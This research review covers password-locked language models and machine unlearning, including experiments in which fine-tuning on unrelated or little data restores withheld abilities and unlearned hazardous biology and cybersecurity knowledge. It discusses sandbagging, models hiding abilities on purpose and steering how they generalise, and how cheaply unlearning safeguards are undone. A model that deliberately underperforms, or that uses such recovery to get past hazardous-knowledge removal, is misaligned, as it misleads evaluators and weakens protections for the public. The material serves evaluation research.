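# When fine-tuning on unrelated data restores hidden abilities: evidence for a shared suppression mechanism in language models

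## What does it mean for a model to hide something it can do?

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) trained a small chat model, Zephyr-7B, to lose its knowledge of biology. Its score on multiple-choice biology questions fell from 64.6% to 9.7%. After they trained it further on general web text, its score rose to 59.9%.

In 2024, several groups reported that language models trained to withhold an ability or lose some knowledge regained the missing performance after further training on another subject or on ordinary text. The new data did not seem to contain the missing answers. One possible explanation is that the answers were in the model all along and that a single mechanism, common to many subjects, was suppressing them. How far the experiments support this depends on what "in the model" means, what the initial training did, and exactly what the further training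 contained.

### Having an ability and showing it

A language model computes its output from its weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts in small steps until the model predicts text well. Knowledge of a subject such as biology is not stored in a separate block of weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes facts as entangled with one another across the weights, so that changing one can disturb unrelated ones. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a database, where someone can find a record and delete it. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. It adjusts the same weights, so fine-tuning on one subject can alter what the model does on another.

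A model may also have capabilities it does not show. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well to inputs representative of the task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the skill. For translating single French words, an instruction to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary is not. If a reasonable prompt exists but the examiner does not know it, the capability is hidden from that examiner, whether or not the model intends to hide it.

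This definition leaves out abilities that come back only under fine-tuning, which are the ones at issue in the biology result. Of the alternative prompts that Doshi and Stickland tried on the unlearned Zephyr-7B, the best, a translation of the questions into Telugu, raised its score only to 29.8%. Describing these abilities requires another concept, based on the model's weights rather than on prompts. Suppression is a change that stops a model from showing knowledge or skill that its weights still contain. The lock is whatever does the suppressing, whether or not anyone has located it, and unlocking is the return of suppressed performance after further training.

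Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder than showing that it has one, because even after many failures, another prompt might succeed. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it did not, so they knew that the better performance was available. They could then fine-tune such a password-locked model without using the password and measure how much of that performance returned. Researchers don't have this certainty with unlearned models, since whether the knowledge survived is the point in dispute.

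### Suppression and erasure

Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. The experimenter uses a forget set of content to remove and a retain set of content to keep. The name suggests erasure, meaning that the weights no longer carry the information, but the term is often used more loosely. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) defines unlearning as the ability to "selectively forget or suppress" knowledge, which covers both erasure and suppression.

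The usual ideal of erasure is a model retrained from scratch on all the original data except the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) state in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the unlearned model should behave as if it had never trained on the forget set. Because training is partly random, two runs on identical data yield somewhat different models, so strictly the unlearned model should be compared with the full range of models that retraining could produce.

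Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, propose reserving the term "machine unlearning" for methods that approximate this ideal. They reason that a model that refuses every question about the forget set scores near zero, whereas a retrained model might still infer some answers from what it does know. A low score is therefore weak evidence of erasure, and a score near zero can even be evidence against it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) adds that recoverable traces can remain inside the network even when its outputs no longer show them.

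The ideal comparison, a model retrained without the relevant data, is seldom available. Retraining a large model costs too much, and for a topic as broad as biology it is unclear which documents to leave out. Bogen and colleagues explain that a developer can remove discrete pieces of data from the training set, but cannot in the same way remove a general pattern the model has learned from many of them. Most studies of hazardous knowledge therefore have no retrained model to compare with, and use recovery experiments as a partial substitute.

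Shankar and colleagues add a level between the two categories, where unlearning has weakened the knowledge inside the network and only part of it can come back. Their July 2026 survey covers several families of unlearning methods and finds none that produces a model equivalent to a retrained one.

### Three ways to unlearn

Ordinary training computes a loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text, and adjusts the weights to lower it. Gradient ascent instead adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the forget set, which is meant to undo what the model learned from that material. However, the loss has no upper limit, and examples the model already fails to predict keep changing the weights as strongly as before. Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent on its own soon makes a model produce gibberish, and experimenters commonly combine it with ordinary training on the retain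 set.

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) as the remedy. NPO trains the model to avoid each forget-set answer, and its updates shrink as the answer becomes less likely. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to an answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. When the method's one setting, β, is 1, each example's update is the gradient ascent update multiplied by 2r/(1 + r). This factor starts at 1 and falls to about 0.02 by the time the answer is a hundred times less likely.

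Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts earlier in the computation, on the activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes at each layer. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to remove hazardous knowledge. Training pushes the activations at one chosen layer toward a fixed random vector on forget-set text and keeps them close to the original model's on retain-set text. A LessWrong post, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, describes the effect as scrambling the activations on hazardous data and leaving them unchanged elsewhere. A model ignorant of virology would not compute a random vector when processing text about a virus, so RMU is not even designed to reach the retrained ideal.

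Gradient ascent is meant, at least in spirit, to achieve removal, and the survey *SoK* (2025) associates it with methods intended for that purpose. Yoon and colleagues also sort methods by intent, but they count gradient ascent and NPO as ways of making certain outputs less likely, and RMU as obfuscation.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, used models small enough to retrain, so they could check the first two against real retrained models. They taught models of up to 1.7 billion weights two batches of invented facts, and trained a counterpart on the same data without the batch to be forgotten. Gradient ascent and NPO left models about twice as far from the counterpart as methods that steered the model back toward its state before it was trained on the facts. Yang and Yeung acknowledge that this distance is a flawed measure because it relies on wordings that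 appeared in training. When they tested reworded versions, 77 to 87% of the models from loss-based methods, which include gradient ascent and NPO, still held some of the facts. This is good evidence of suppression for invented facts in small models, but they did not test RMU.

### The question sets

Most of the experiments measure knowledge with multiple-choice questions. MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, has 15,908 questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional medicine. Researchers use it both to choose subjects to suppress and to check that unlearning has left other knowledge intact. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 questions in its published version, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and the rest on chemistry. Experts wrote them to test knowledge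 close to hazardous information without revealing any. As Yoon and colleagues observe, WMDP does not correspond to a specific part of a model's training data, and a lower score shows that a capability has been suppressed, not that the model matches a retrained one.

Every question in both sets has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. By the usual standard, unlearning succeeds if it lowers accuracy on the target subject to about that level and leaves accuracy on other subjects unchanged. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B scored 29.9% on WMDP biology, compared with 64.4% for the original model, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

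Doshi and Stickland's model fell to 9.7%, far below the score expected from guessing, because it often gave no answer at all. When it did answer, it was right 38.6% of the time. Łucki and colleagues avoid this problem by counting whichever of the four letters the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, so a missing answer cannot lower the score. Where missing answers count as errors, part of any later recovery may come from the model answering more often rather than from regained knowledge.

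### Two tests that look alike

In this field, "unrelated data" means training data from which a model could not learn or infer the tested answers, though the data may resemble the test in form. Two rather different experiments use such data.

Suppose an experimenter suppresses a model's ability to answer history and biology questions, then retrains it on history. If it also improves at biology, that is cross-subject recovery. Greenblatt and colleagues tested for this in password-locked models, and Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested for it in models that had undergone unlearning. In their MMLU experiments, Deeb and Roger sorted the subjects into ten categories with little information in common. They applied unlearning to five categories and used the other five as the retain set. They then retrained the model on four of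 the unlearned categories and tested it on the fifth.

Suppose instead that the experimenter suppresses biology and then trains the model on material that was never suppressed. Doshi and Stickland used web text, and Łucki and colleagues used Wikipedia articles and examples from the retain set.

When a model's history and biology abilities are both suppressed, training it on history rewards answers that the suppression had blocked. This pushes directly against whatever blocks history, so if biology improves too, the same mechanism may have been blocking both. Training on web text, which was never suppressed, exerts no such direct push. If biology returns anyway, that shows the suppression was weak, but not that the subjects shared a mechanism, because two separate weak mechanisms would also both fail. Training on web text is therefore the natural control for a cross-subject experiment. If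 it restores biology as much as training on history does, the recovery gives no particular reason to think that the two subjects shared a mechanism.

Researchers tend to pool the two kinds of experiment. Łucki and colleagues, for instance, present Deeb and Roger's results as support for their own finding that unlearning obfuscates knowledge instead of removing it. Pooling is fair for that conclusion, since either experiment can reveal knowledge that survived. It is less fair when the results are used as evidence for a shared suppression mechanism, meaning a single mechanism that suppresses knowledge of several subjects, so that weakening it restores them all.

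### From recovery to a shared lock

The argument for a shared suppression mechanism has three steps. First, performance on the suppressed subject recovered after fine-tuning on unrelated data. Second, that data could not have taught the model the missing answers, so the weights must still have contained them. Third, since training on one subject restored performance on another, a common mechanism had been suppressing both.

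To show that an ability has returned, researchers have to compare the model's score with chance and with the original model's score. They also have to count wrong answers separately from missing ones. A rise from 10% to 25% could come entirely from a model that has started guessing.

The claim about teaching is harder to establish. Deeb and Roger require that the training facts not help a model guess the test facts. They also define erasure formally, as the weights containing no information about which answer was true. The first requirement suggests a control in which a model that never learned the test facts gets the same training. If its score rises, some of the apparent recovery came from teaching, or from practice at answering questions of that type.

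Even if both of these steps hold, they establish only that the knowledge was suppressed. Showing that a shared mechanism suppressed it takes more evidence, because separate, fragile mechanisms would produce much the same scores. So would general repair, in which training restores damaged language or question-answering skill without removing any suppression. A model that produces gibberish after gradient ascent fails biology questions for the same reason it fails all the others, so any training that restores its command of language will probably raise its biology score.

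## Does training on one withheld subject bring back the others?

Training a password-locked model on one withheld subject usually brings back the others. Greenblatt and colleagues locked small language models on several subjects at once, trained them to answer well in only one, and found that accuracy rose in the rest, even when every subject had its own password. These gains are unlikely to come from a general repair of the models' language, because the locked models' language was intact and they still made recognisable but poor attempts at each task. It is less clear how much we can infer about the lock from this spread, and that depends on how the locking worked.

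### How the locks were made

A policy, in this literature, is a rule for answering: given a problem, it produces an answer, usually with some randomness. Greenblatt and colleagues needed two of them. The strong policy, S, gives roughly the best answers they could get from the model they meant to lock, and the weak policy, W, gives the answers of a much weaker model. They then trained the model on the dataset

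D = {(x, y) : y ∼ W(x)} ∪ {(p + x + p, y) : y ∼ S(x)}

where x is a problem, y is an answer sampled from the policy, and p is the password. Both halves draw their problems from the same pool, and in the second half the password stands before and after each problem.

The default password was an innocuous sentence stating that the problem was special. The researchers inserted a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish or a string of chess moves, in 80% of the weak examples and no password in the other 20%. Because of the wrong passwords, the model had to learn the default sentence and could not react to just any odd addition.

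They applied this to four realistic tasks, using models that were small even by the standards of 2024.

| Task | Problems | Model they locked | Weak answers from | Strong answers from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | The same model, fine-tuned on GPT-4's solutions |
| MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 12,500 | DeepSeek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | The same model, unchanged |
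| Explaining the fault in a piece of code | 3,726 | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | The same model, after further training on critiques |
| MMLU | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | The correct answers themselves |

The small Pythia models often did not meaningfully attempt the task on their own, so the researchers first fine-tuned them to imitate the strong policy. This step simulates an examiner who can always supply at least poor examples of the desired behavior. For MMLU, they also put one correctly answered question into every prompt. The locked model therefore learned to answer badly even right after seeing a correct answer, which makes the lock harder to bypass by showing it examples.

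The researchers divided each set of problems into four parts: 10% for training the weak policy, 40% for locking, 30% for unlocking and 20% for testing. No unlocking run reused a problem from the locking data. Accuracy is the share of test problems the model gets right when it always picks its most probable next word, averaged over three runs.

### How easily the lock gives way

To unlock a model, the researchers fine-tuned it on demonstrations (problems paired with good answers) that left out the password. On tasks that call for long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, provided the model trained on it hundreds of times. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation* (Krasheninnikov, 2024) attributes the difference to MMLU's multiple-choice format, in which each answer is a single letter and each example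 therefore carries very little information.

Code critiques were a partial exception. Training on reference critiques left the model well short of its accuracy with the password, and only training on critiques written by the strong policy brought it up to that level. Greenblatt and colleagues suspect that the model could not imitate the reference critiques well. They also chose the number of training passes by test accuracy, which probably inflates all the recovered scores, though the effect should be small because there were only three options.

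The quality of the demonstrations mattered. When the answers came from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below what they could do with the password. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations. The model attempts problems, and training reinforces the correct attempts. This recovered most of the performance on code and critiques when the locked model occasionally succeeded without the password. On MATH, a model locked to imitate Pythia-1B found so few correct solutions that training had little to reinforce.

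Prompting was much less effective than training at restoring the hidden ability. On MATH, the researchers tried up to ten worked examples, two simple jailbreaks, and paraphrases and fragments of the password. Only wordings very close to the real password raised accuracy. In one variation, they replaced the password with a difference in language and notation, training the model to do well on problems in English and badly on problems in Spanish with a different mathematical notation. This lock was as easy to undo as the password lock. Training on a few good Spanish solutions was enough, although the model had never seen one during locking.

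These results make any spread from one subject to another less surprising. If one example drawn from the whole range of MATH problems is nearly enough to unlock all of them, it would be odd if hundreds of algebra examples left geometry locked. Greenblatt and colleagues make the same point about their own MATH results.

### From one subject to another

For the cross-subject tests, the researchers gave a locked model 512 good demonstrations from a single subject and measured its accuracy on all of them. They ran four versions:

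- **MATH by category.** They merged the dataset's own categories into algebra, geometry (with precalculus) and numbers (number theory, counting and probability).
- **MATH by difficulty.** They used the dataset's five levels and merged the two easiest.
- **MMLU by subject group.** The groups were biology (with medicine and psychology), law and business, STEM, and a miscellaneous group that runs from econometrics to world religions. The prompt named the category of each question.
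- **Code and MATH.** They locked one model on both tasks and trained it on one of them.

The table gives approximate accuracies, each averaged over all subjects in the test. "Before" is the locked model's accuracy without a password, and "after" is the same model's accuracy once it has trained on one subject. The last two columns are for models with a separate password for each subject.

| Test | One password: before | After | Separate passwords: before | After |
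|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH by category | 3% | about 45% | 3% | about 45% |
| MATH by difficulty | 4% | about 50% | 31% | 47–50% |
| MMLU by group | 35% | 50–60% | 39% | 56–58% |
| Code and MATH | 5% | 27–30% | 5% | 25–30% |

With one password, training on any single category of MATH did as well as training on a mixture of all of them. This is the weakest evidence among the results because the categories overlap. For example, a precalculus problem usually involves algebra.

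MMLU is more informative because its groups share less content. Recovery depended on which group supplied the demonstrations, and some groups unlocked the rest less completely than a mixed sample did. The locked model already scored about 35%, ten points above guessing, which left a range of only about 25 points for measuring recovery.

Code and MATH are the least similar pair, at least on the surface, since one asks for a working program and the other for mathematical reasoning that leads to an answer. Their average scores can mislead because they include the subject the model has just trained on. The model scored about 5% when locked and about 30% with the password, so if only the trained task had recovered, the run trained on code and the run trained on MATH would each have averaged less than 20%. Both averaged well above that, so the other task must have recovered too. A second chart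 in the appendix leaves out the trained subject and also shows strong recovery on the others, even when the researchers cut the number of demonstrations to four, or to sixteen for MMLU.

### A separate password for each subject

When a single password unlocks every subject, training on one subject is almost bound to restore some ability in the others. The easiest way for a model to fit the locking data is to learn one check, whether the password is present, and to answer well or badly accordingly, whatever the subject. Any training that overrides this check for biology will probably override it for law too, so the result is better evidence of how the researchers built the lock than of how models store or withhold knowledge.

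Greenblatt and colleagues therefore locked a second set of models with a different password for each subject. The training data now paired a problem with the strong policy's answer only if the prompt contained the password for that problem's subject. Otherwise it used the weak policy's answer, even if the prompt contained a password for another subject, such as an algebra password in front of a geometry problem. To fit this data, a model has to identify the problem's subject and check that the password matches it.

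Recovery still spread to the subjects left out of the unlocking data. It was about as strong on those subjects as with one shared password, and a handful of demonstrations was again enough. The same was true when the two "subjects" were MATH in English and MATH in Spanish with the altered notation.

However, the models with separate passwords were less effectively locked than the single-password models, doing better without a password and worse with one. The problem was greatest where the subjects are hard to tell apart, as with difficulty levels. To decide whether a password fits, the model must first judge whether a problem is level 3 or level 4, and the wording doesn't reliably show which it is. The model locked by difficulty scored 31% without a password, compared with 4% for its single-password counterpart. It showed more than half of its ability before any unlocking, so its recovery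 to just under 50% is weak evidence either way.

MMLU has a milder version of the same problem, since its separately locked model started at 39% and had less than 20 points to regain. The other two tests are less affected. With separate passwords, the lock on MATH categories still held accuracy down to about 3%, and the lock on code and MATH to about 5%, the same as with a single password. The code and MATH test is the study's best single piece of evidence for cross-subject recovery, because training on one subject brought back the other even though the locks were strong, the passwords were distinct and a model can easily distinguish programming tasks from mathematics problems.

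Greenblatt and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation only, that correct answers in general remain more salient to the model than correct answers in one subject, even after training designed to make that subject stand out. "Salient" here means roughly that the model learns the behaviour more readily from new training. Good biology answers are equally consistent with learning to answer biology questions correctly and learning to answer all questions correctly. The unlocking data contained no law question with a poor answer, so nothing in it counted against the broader lesson. The researchers had tried to favour the narrower lesson by tying each password to a subject and naming the category in every MMLU prompt, but the models still learned the broader one.

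This reading depends on how the new training generalises, and it does not require a single suppression mechanism in the network. Separate passwords do not rule out a single mechanism, though, since a model could recognise four passwords and still produce poor answers in the same way for each subject.

### A subject left out of the lock

The researchers also tested the reverse, whether locking spreads. They locked models on all but one part of a dataset, such as every MMLU group except biology, and then tested them on the part left out. They did this for each category and difficulty level of MATH and for each MMLU group. Without the password, the models performed poorly on that part too, although they had not been trained to do so.

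The researchers then trained these models on good demonstrations from the left-out subject. The paper's two descriptions of the result seem to conflict. According to the main text, such training "isn't very effective", but according to the appendix, it needs about as many demonstrations as unlocking an ordinary locked model, which is very few for MATH.

The appendix chart resolves most of the ambiguity in the main text. It plots accuracy in the left-out subject for ordinary locked models and for models whose locking data omitted that subject, and the two recover at a similar rate. The main text therefore makes most sense as a comparison between these two groups, which found that a model is no easier to unlock through a subject missing from its locking data. The chart does not measure whether training on the left-out subject restores the subjects that were in the locking data, so it is not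 evidence that cross-subject recovery fails.

This experiment may matter more to the question of a shared lock than its place in an appendix suggests. A model that withholds biology answers without having seen any biology examples during locking cannot be relying on a lock specific to biology. The suppression mechanism was therefore general from the start, at least in the ordinary models with one password. Recovery experiments support that conclusion only indirectly.

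### Training on poor answers

Fine-tuning changes a model in many ways, and some of those changes might weaken a lock regardless of what the training data contains. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on a few answers from the weak policy, the kind of answers the models were already giving. This should not have changed accuracy, but accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks.

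They do not know why this happens. They tried to remove the effect by strengthening the locks in several ways, but only one worked reliably, and only for MMLU. Their first MMLU lock had trained the model to copy another model's probabilities for the four options when the password was present. Training on poor answers weakened that lock much more easily than the later version, which used the correct answers. A lock's strength evidently depends on details of how it was made that are unrelated to the subject.

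The check also works as a control for the main results. The weak answers had the same form as the good ones and came from the same kinds of problems, so if practice with the format or general disturbance of the weights had caused the recovery, training on weak answers should have worked nearly as well. It produced only a small part of the effect, and it worked best when the researchers trained for four times as many passes as they did with good demonstrations. This suggests that most of the recovery in these models depended on seeing correct answers. However, the researchers made this comparison only within each task, and nobody has tested it across subjects, for example by training on weak biology answers and testing on law.

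Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* gives more weight to the weak-answer effect, the finding that memorising weak examples can bring out strong behaviour in password-locked models. It lists this as one of several signs that deliberately built test models may be "shallow", and so a poor guide to behaviour with deeper roots in a model's training.

### Locks built in from the start

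All of these models were trained at length to predict text, then briefly to hide some of their abilities. Earlier research had suggested that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes, which further training can easily undo, so the results might reflect the order of training more than anything specific to hidden abilities.

Testing this required training models from scratch, so the researchers used small ones, with 18 million weights, and an artificial task. Each problem lists two or more of 32 simple functions and gives four digits to apply them to in order. For example, a prompt might list functions 3 and 5 and give the digits 1 6 1 8. The correct continuation is 0 9 0 7, the result of applying function 3, followed by 0 0 7 9, the result of applying function 5 to 0 9 0 7. The weak policy treats 16 of the 32 functions as if they did nothing.

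Some models were trained on the locking data from the first step, while others learned to do the task properly before being fine-tuned into the lock. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock to the same level. Among the models locked later, more locking data made the lock harder to undo. Even the most resistant of these eventually unlocked, and the number of demonstrations needed was still small in absolute terms.

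Greenblatt and colleagues take this as support for their main experiments, and it does support the claim that fine-tuning can reveal a hidden ability. It is weaker support for the claim that recovery spreads between subjects, because the artificial task measured how much data unlocking needed and did not test whether unlocking one group of functions unlocked another. If locks added late in training are easier to undo in general, they may also be easier to undo by accident, through training on a neighbouring subject. Cross-subject recovery could therefore be weaker in a model that had learned to withhold from the beginning.

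### How natural hiding might differ

The authors list three ways in which a password-locked model may differ from a model whose abilities are hidden for some other reason.

First, the locked model's internal computations may be simpler. A password lock can amount to one hard-coded condition, whereas a natural failure to show an ability may depend on context in much more complicated ways. Second, reinforcement learning may work better on the locked model than it would on a real one. The researchers had trained the weak policy to imitate the strong one, so the locked model occasionally succeeded and training could reinforce those successes, but a real model might never succeed.

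The third difference concerns salience, which matters most for the spread between subjects. During locking, the model trained directly on excellent answers to the same kind of problems as those in the test. Even without the password, good answers were probably more available to it than to a model that had never practised them. The paper attributes cross-subject recovery to the salience of correct answers, so a setup that makes them unusually salient is likely to overstate how far recovery spreads.

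To remedy this, they suggest that researchers could hide a skill that the original model shows only occasionally, or one that arises from combining several simpler skills when the model never trained on the combination. Researchers could also get the weak answers by prompting the same model to behave incompetently, instead of using a smaller model. Those answers would be easier for the locked model to imitate.

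In a post on the project, Roger and Greenblatt caution that their generalisation results may be overoptimistic. Nobody in their experiments tried to control what a locked model learned from its unlocking data, and it generalised broadly by default. A model that was hiding an ability on purpose might be able to influence how it generalised, and keep law locked while unlocking biology. As a stricter test, they suggest letting an opposing team retrain the model at intervals during the unlocking, as long as it continues to fit the training data reasonably well. They still think the study gives good reason to expect that hidden abilities are fairly easy to bring out in current kinds of language model, as long as good answers are salient.

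### Newer models

Later studies have confirmed that training on the hidden subject easily undoes password locks. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, rebuilt the locks on eleven newer models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Fine-tuning recovered 90 to 103% of the accuracy lost without the password, and the largest models were no more resistant than the small ones. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones. Training consistently brought out the hidden performance, but prompting was unreliable.

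No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly repeated the test between subjects by training a newer model to withhold answers on several subjects, fine-tuning it on one and measuring the others. Le and colleagues come closest, finding that an edit to a model's activations, derived from school science questions, also released withheld answers on hazardous biology. This is evidence about what the suppression of different subjects has in common inside the network, but it doesn't involve fine-tuning on another subject.

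Another recent result strengthens the case for repeating the cross-subject test. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report training a password-locked 35-billion-weight Qwen model on unrelated chat responses. Before the training, the model found 0.7% of the software flaws it was meant to withhold, and afterward it found 31.4%. The same model without a lock found 32.0% after the same training. Ordinary chat data therefore removed nearly all of the suppression in that model, so a modern version of the cross-subject test would need a control run on such data.

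## Does unrelated text bring back knowledge that was supposedly removed?

In most experiments from 2024 and 2025, unlearned models regained most of their lost accuracy after training on web pages, harmless biology papers or school mathematics. Whether this training unlocks hidden knowledge or repairs the model more generally is harder to tell, because unlearning often damages a model's command of language. In one contrary result, unlearned models trained on Wikipedia articles remained well below their original scores.

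### Training on web text

Doshi and Stickland ran their web-text experiment on two chat models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, with two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU. LLMU is a form of gradient ascent with a penalty that keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original model's.

They applied both methods to two tasks. The first was to remove knowledge of biology as a whole. The forget set was Wikipedia articles from biology categories, including stray ones such as biographies of biologists, which the researchers kept to test the methods on untidy data. The retain set came from history, physics and philosophy, and they tested the models on ten MMLU subjects, from anatomy to virology. The second task was to remove the biology and cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP tests, with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. For Zephyr with RMU on this task,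 they used the model that Li and colleagues had released.

Results varied a lot between checkpoints, so the researchers needed about ten runs for each combination. They looked for a checkpoint that scored below 20% on the target questions, above 50% on MMLU and above 5 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability. They then trained each model on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and asked the target questions again.

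| Test | Model and method | Original | After unlearning | After web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU biology | Zephyr, LLMU | 64.6% | 7.4% | 64.7% |
| | Zephyr, RMU | 64.6% | 9.7% | 59.9% |
| | Llama, LLMU | 69.6% | 11.7% | 71.3% |
| | Llama, RMU | 69.6% | 13.6% | 69.5% |
| WMDP biology | Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 66.2% |
| | Zephyr, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 65.7% |
| | Llama, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 72.7% |
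| | Llama, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 72.0% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | Zephyr, LLMU | 42.0% | 14.3% | 41.8% |
| | Zephyr, RMU | 42.0% | 10.6% | 41.1% |
| | Llama, LLMU | 46.6% | 1.0% | 47.1% |
| | Llama, RMU | 46.6% | 6.0% | 46.8% |

Eleven of the twelve final scores are within one point of the original or above it. The exception is Zephyr with RMU on MMLU biology, which ended 4.7 points below the original. In most cases, a tenth of the web-text training was enough.

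Unanswered questions explain much of the drop in accuracy under LLMU. On WMDP biology, the unlearned Zephyr answered only about a quarter of the questions, but 68.9% of those answers were right, slightly more than the original model's 66.5%. The questions it still answered may have been easier than the rest. Even so, fine-tuning on web text probably restored mainly this model's tendency to answer.

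With RMU, more of the knowledge itself seemed to be missing. The unlearned Zephyr answered a little over a third of the WMDP biology questions and got 39.1% of those right. After fine-tuning on the web text, it got 65.7% of all the questions right, so its accuracy on the questions it answered was at least 65.7%. Answering more often cannot explain the rise from 39.1%.

Doshi and Stickland conclude that both methods teach the model to block certain answers without removing the information. They don't report training the original models on the same web text, so we can't tell whether small gains over the original, such as Llama's rise from 71.0% to 72.7%, come from the web text itself.

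### Ten examples

Łucki and colleagues tested how little training would be enough to bring the knowledge back. They used the same public RMU model and made two more versions of Zephyr, using multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 had written from WMDP's collection of papers. They trained one version with NPO to avoid the correct answers to hazardous questions. They trained the other with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method of safety training, to prefer one of 80 stock refusals to the correct answer. Refusal training aims only to suppress knowledge, not to remove it, so the DPO model shows what recovery looks like in that case.

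They then fine-tuned each model on ten examples from WMDP's biology retain set, which contains general biology text. The benchmark's makers had excluded the papers the test questions were based on and used keywords to filter out related topics.

| Model | WMDP biology before fine-tuning | After ten examples | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
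| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

The original model scored 64.4%, and fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples restored all three models to full accuracy. The refusal-trained model falls between the two unlearned ones on this test, so the result gives no evidence that unlearning does more than suppress knowledge. NPO resisted recovery best, and Łucki and colleagues think it may change the weights more deeply. It also reduced general ability more than RMU did, with an MMLU score of 52.1% against 57.1%.

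For comparison, five examples from the forget set brought the models to 62.4% (RMU), 47.4% (NPO) and 57.3% (DPO). Ten harmless examples did at least about as much as five hazardous ones. The comparison is rough because the numbers of examples differ, but the forget set should have worked clearly better if the models had been relearning the hazardous content.

Łucki and colleagues count the most likely of the four letters as the model's answer, so none of the gain can come from the models answering more often. Practice with the question format may have helped the NPO and DPO models, which trained on multiple-choice questions, but the RMU model trained on plain text and recovered the most.

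Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, used data less related to biology. They fine-tuned versions of Zephyr that had unlearned WMDP with NPO or RMU on either GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, or AGNews, a set of news stories to classify. Both kinds of training undid the unlearning. RMU initially suppressed biology knowledge more thoroughly than NPO but lost its effect faster, which matches the ranking in the ten-example test.

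Wang and colleagues also looked for a way to prevent this. Their method adds a penalty to the unlearning loss:

L(θ) = ℓᵤ(θ) + λ ‖∇w ℓ(w∘θ; D)‖², evaluated at w = 1

Here θ is the model's weights, ℓᵤ is the ordinary unlearning loss, D is an ordinary fine-tuning dataset such as GSM8K, and w is a single number that scales the model's output. The penalty is large when the loss on D changes quickly as w moves away from 1, because training on D could then lower the loss by changing the model. Unlearning with this penalty therefore favors weights that later training on D will disturb less. Across six fine-tuning tasks, the method was on average 23% more robust than RMU, even though the penalty used only one dataset. The models still learned the new tasks as well as before, so the penalty had not simply made them hard to train. Protection against one task carried over to others, which suggests that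 quite different kinds of training weaken the unlearning in similar ways.

### Could the training simply have mended the model?

The objection that web text merely repaired the models' damaged language has real force for some of Doshi and Stickland's models.

They measured the damage with perplexity, which is the exponential of a model's average loss per token (a word or piece of a word). A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. The table gives perplexity on OpenWebText before the recovery training.

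| Model and method | Original | After unlearning biology | After unlearning WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 7.90 | 2.13 billion | 30,300 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 7.90 | 10.3 | 8.49 |
| Llama, LLMU | 13.6 | 2,870 | 25.7 |
| Llama, RMU | 13.6 | 38.6 | 16.5 |

The first model in the table had a perplexity of 2.13 billion on ordinary web pages. Zephyr's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so assigning every token equal probability would give a perplexity of only 32,000. Training on more such pages must have repaired much of this damage, so the rise in the model's biology score from 7.4% to 64.7% is, by itself, poor evidence of unlocking.

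Even this model still scored above 50% on the rest of MMLU, as the researchers' selection rule required. Perplexity grows exponentially with the average loss, so a minority of tokens that the model predicts extremely badly can make it very high even when the model still does much else well.

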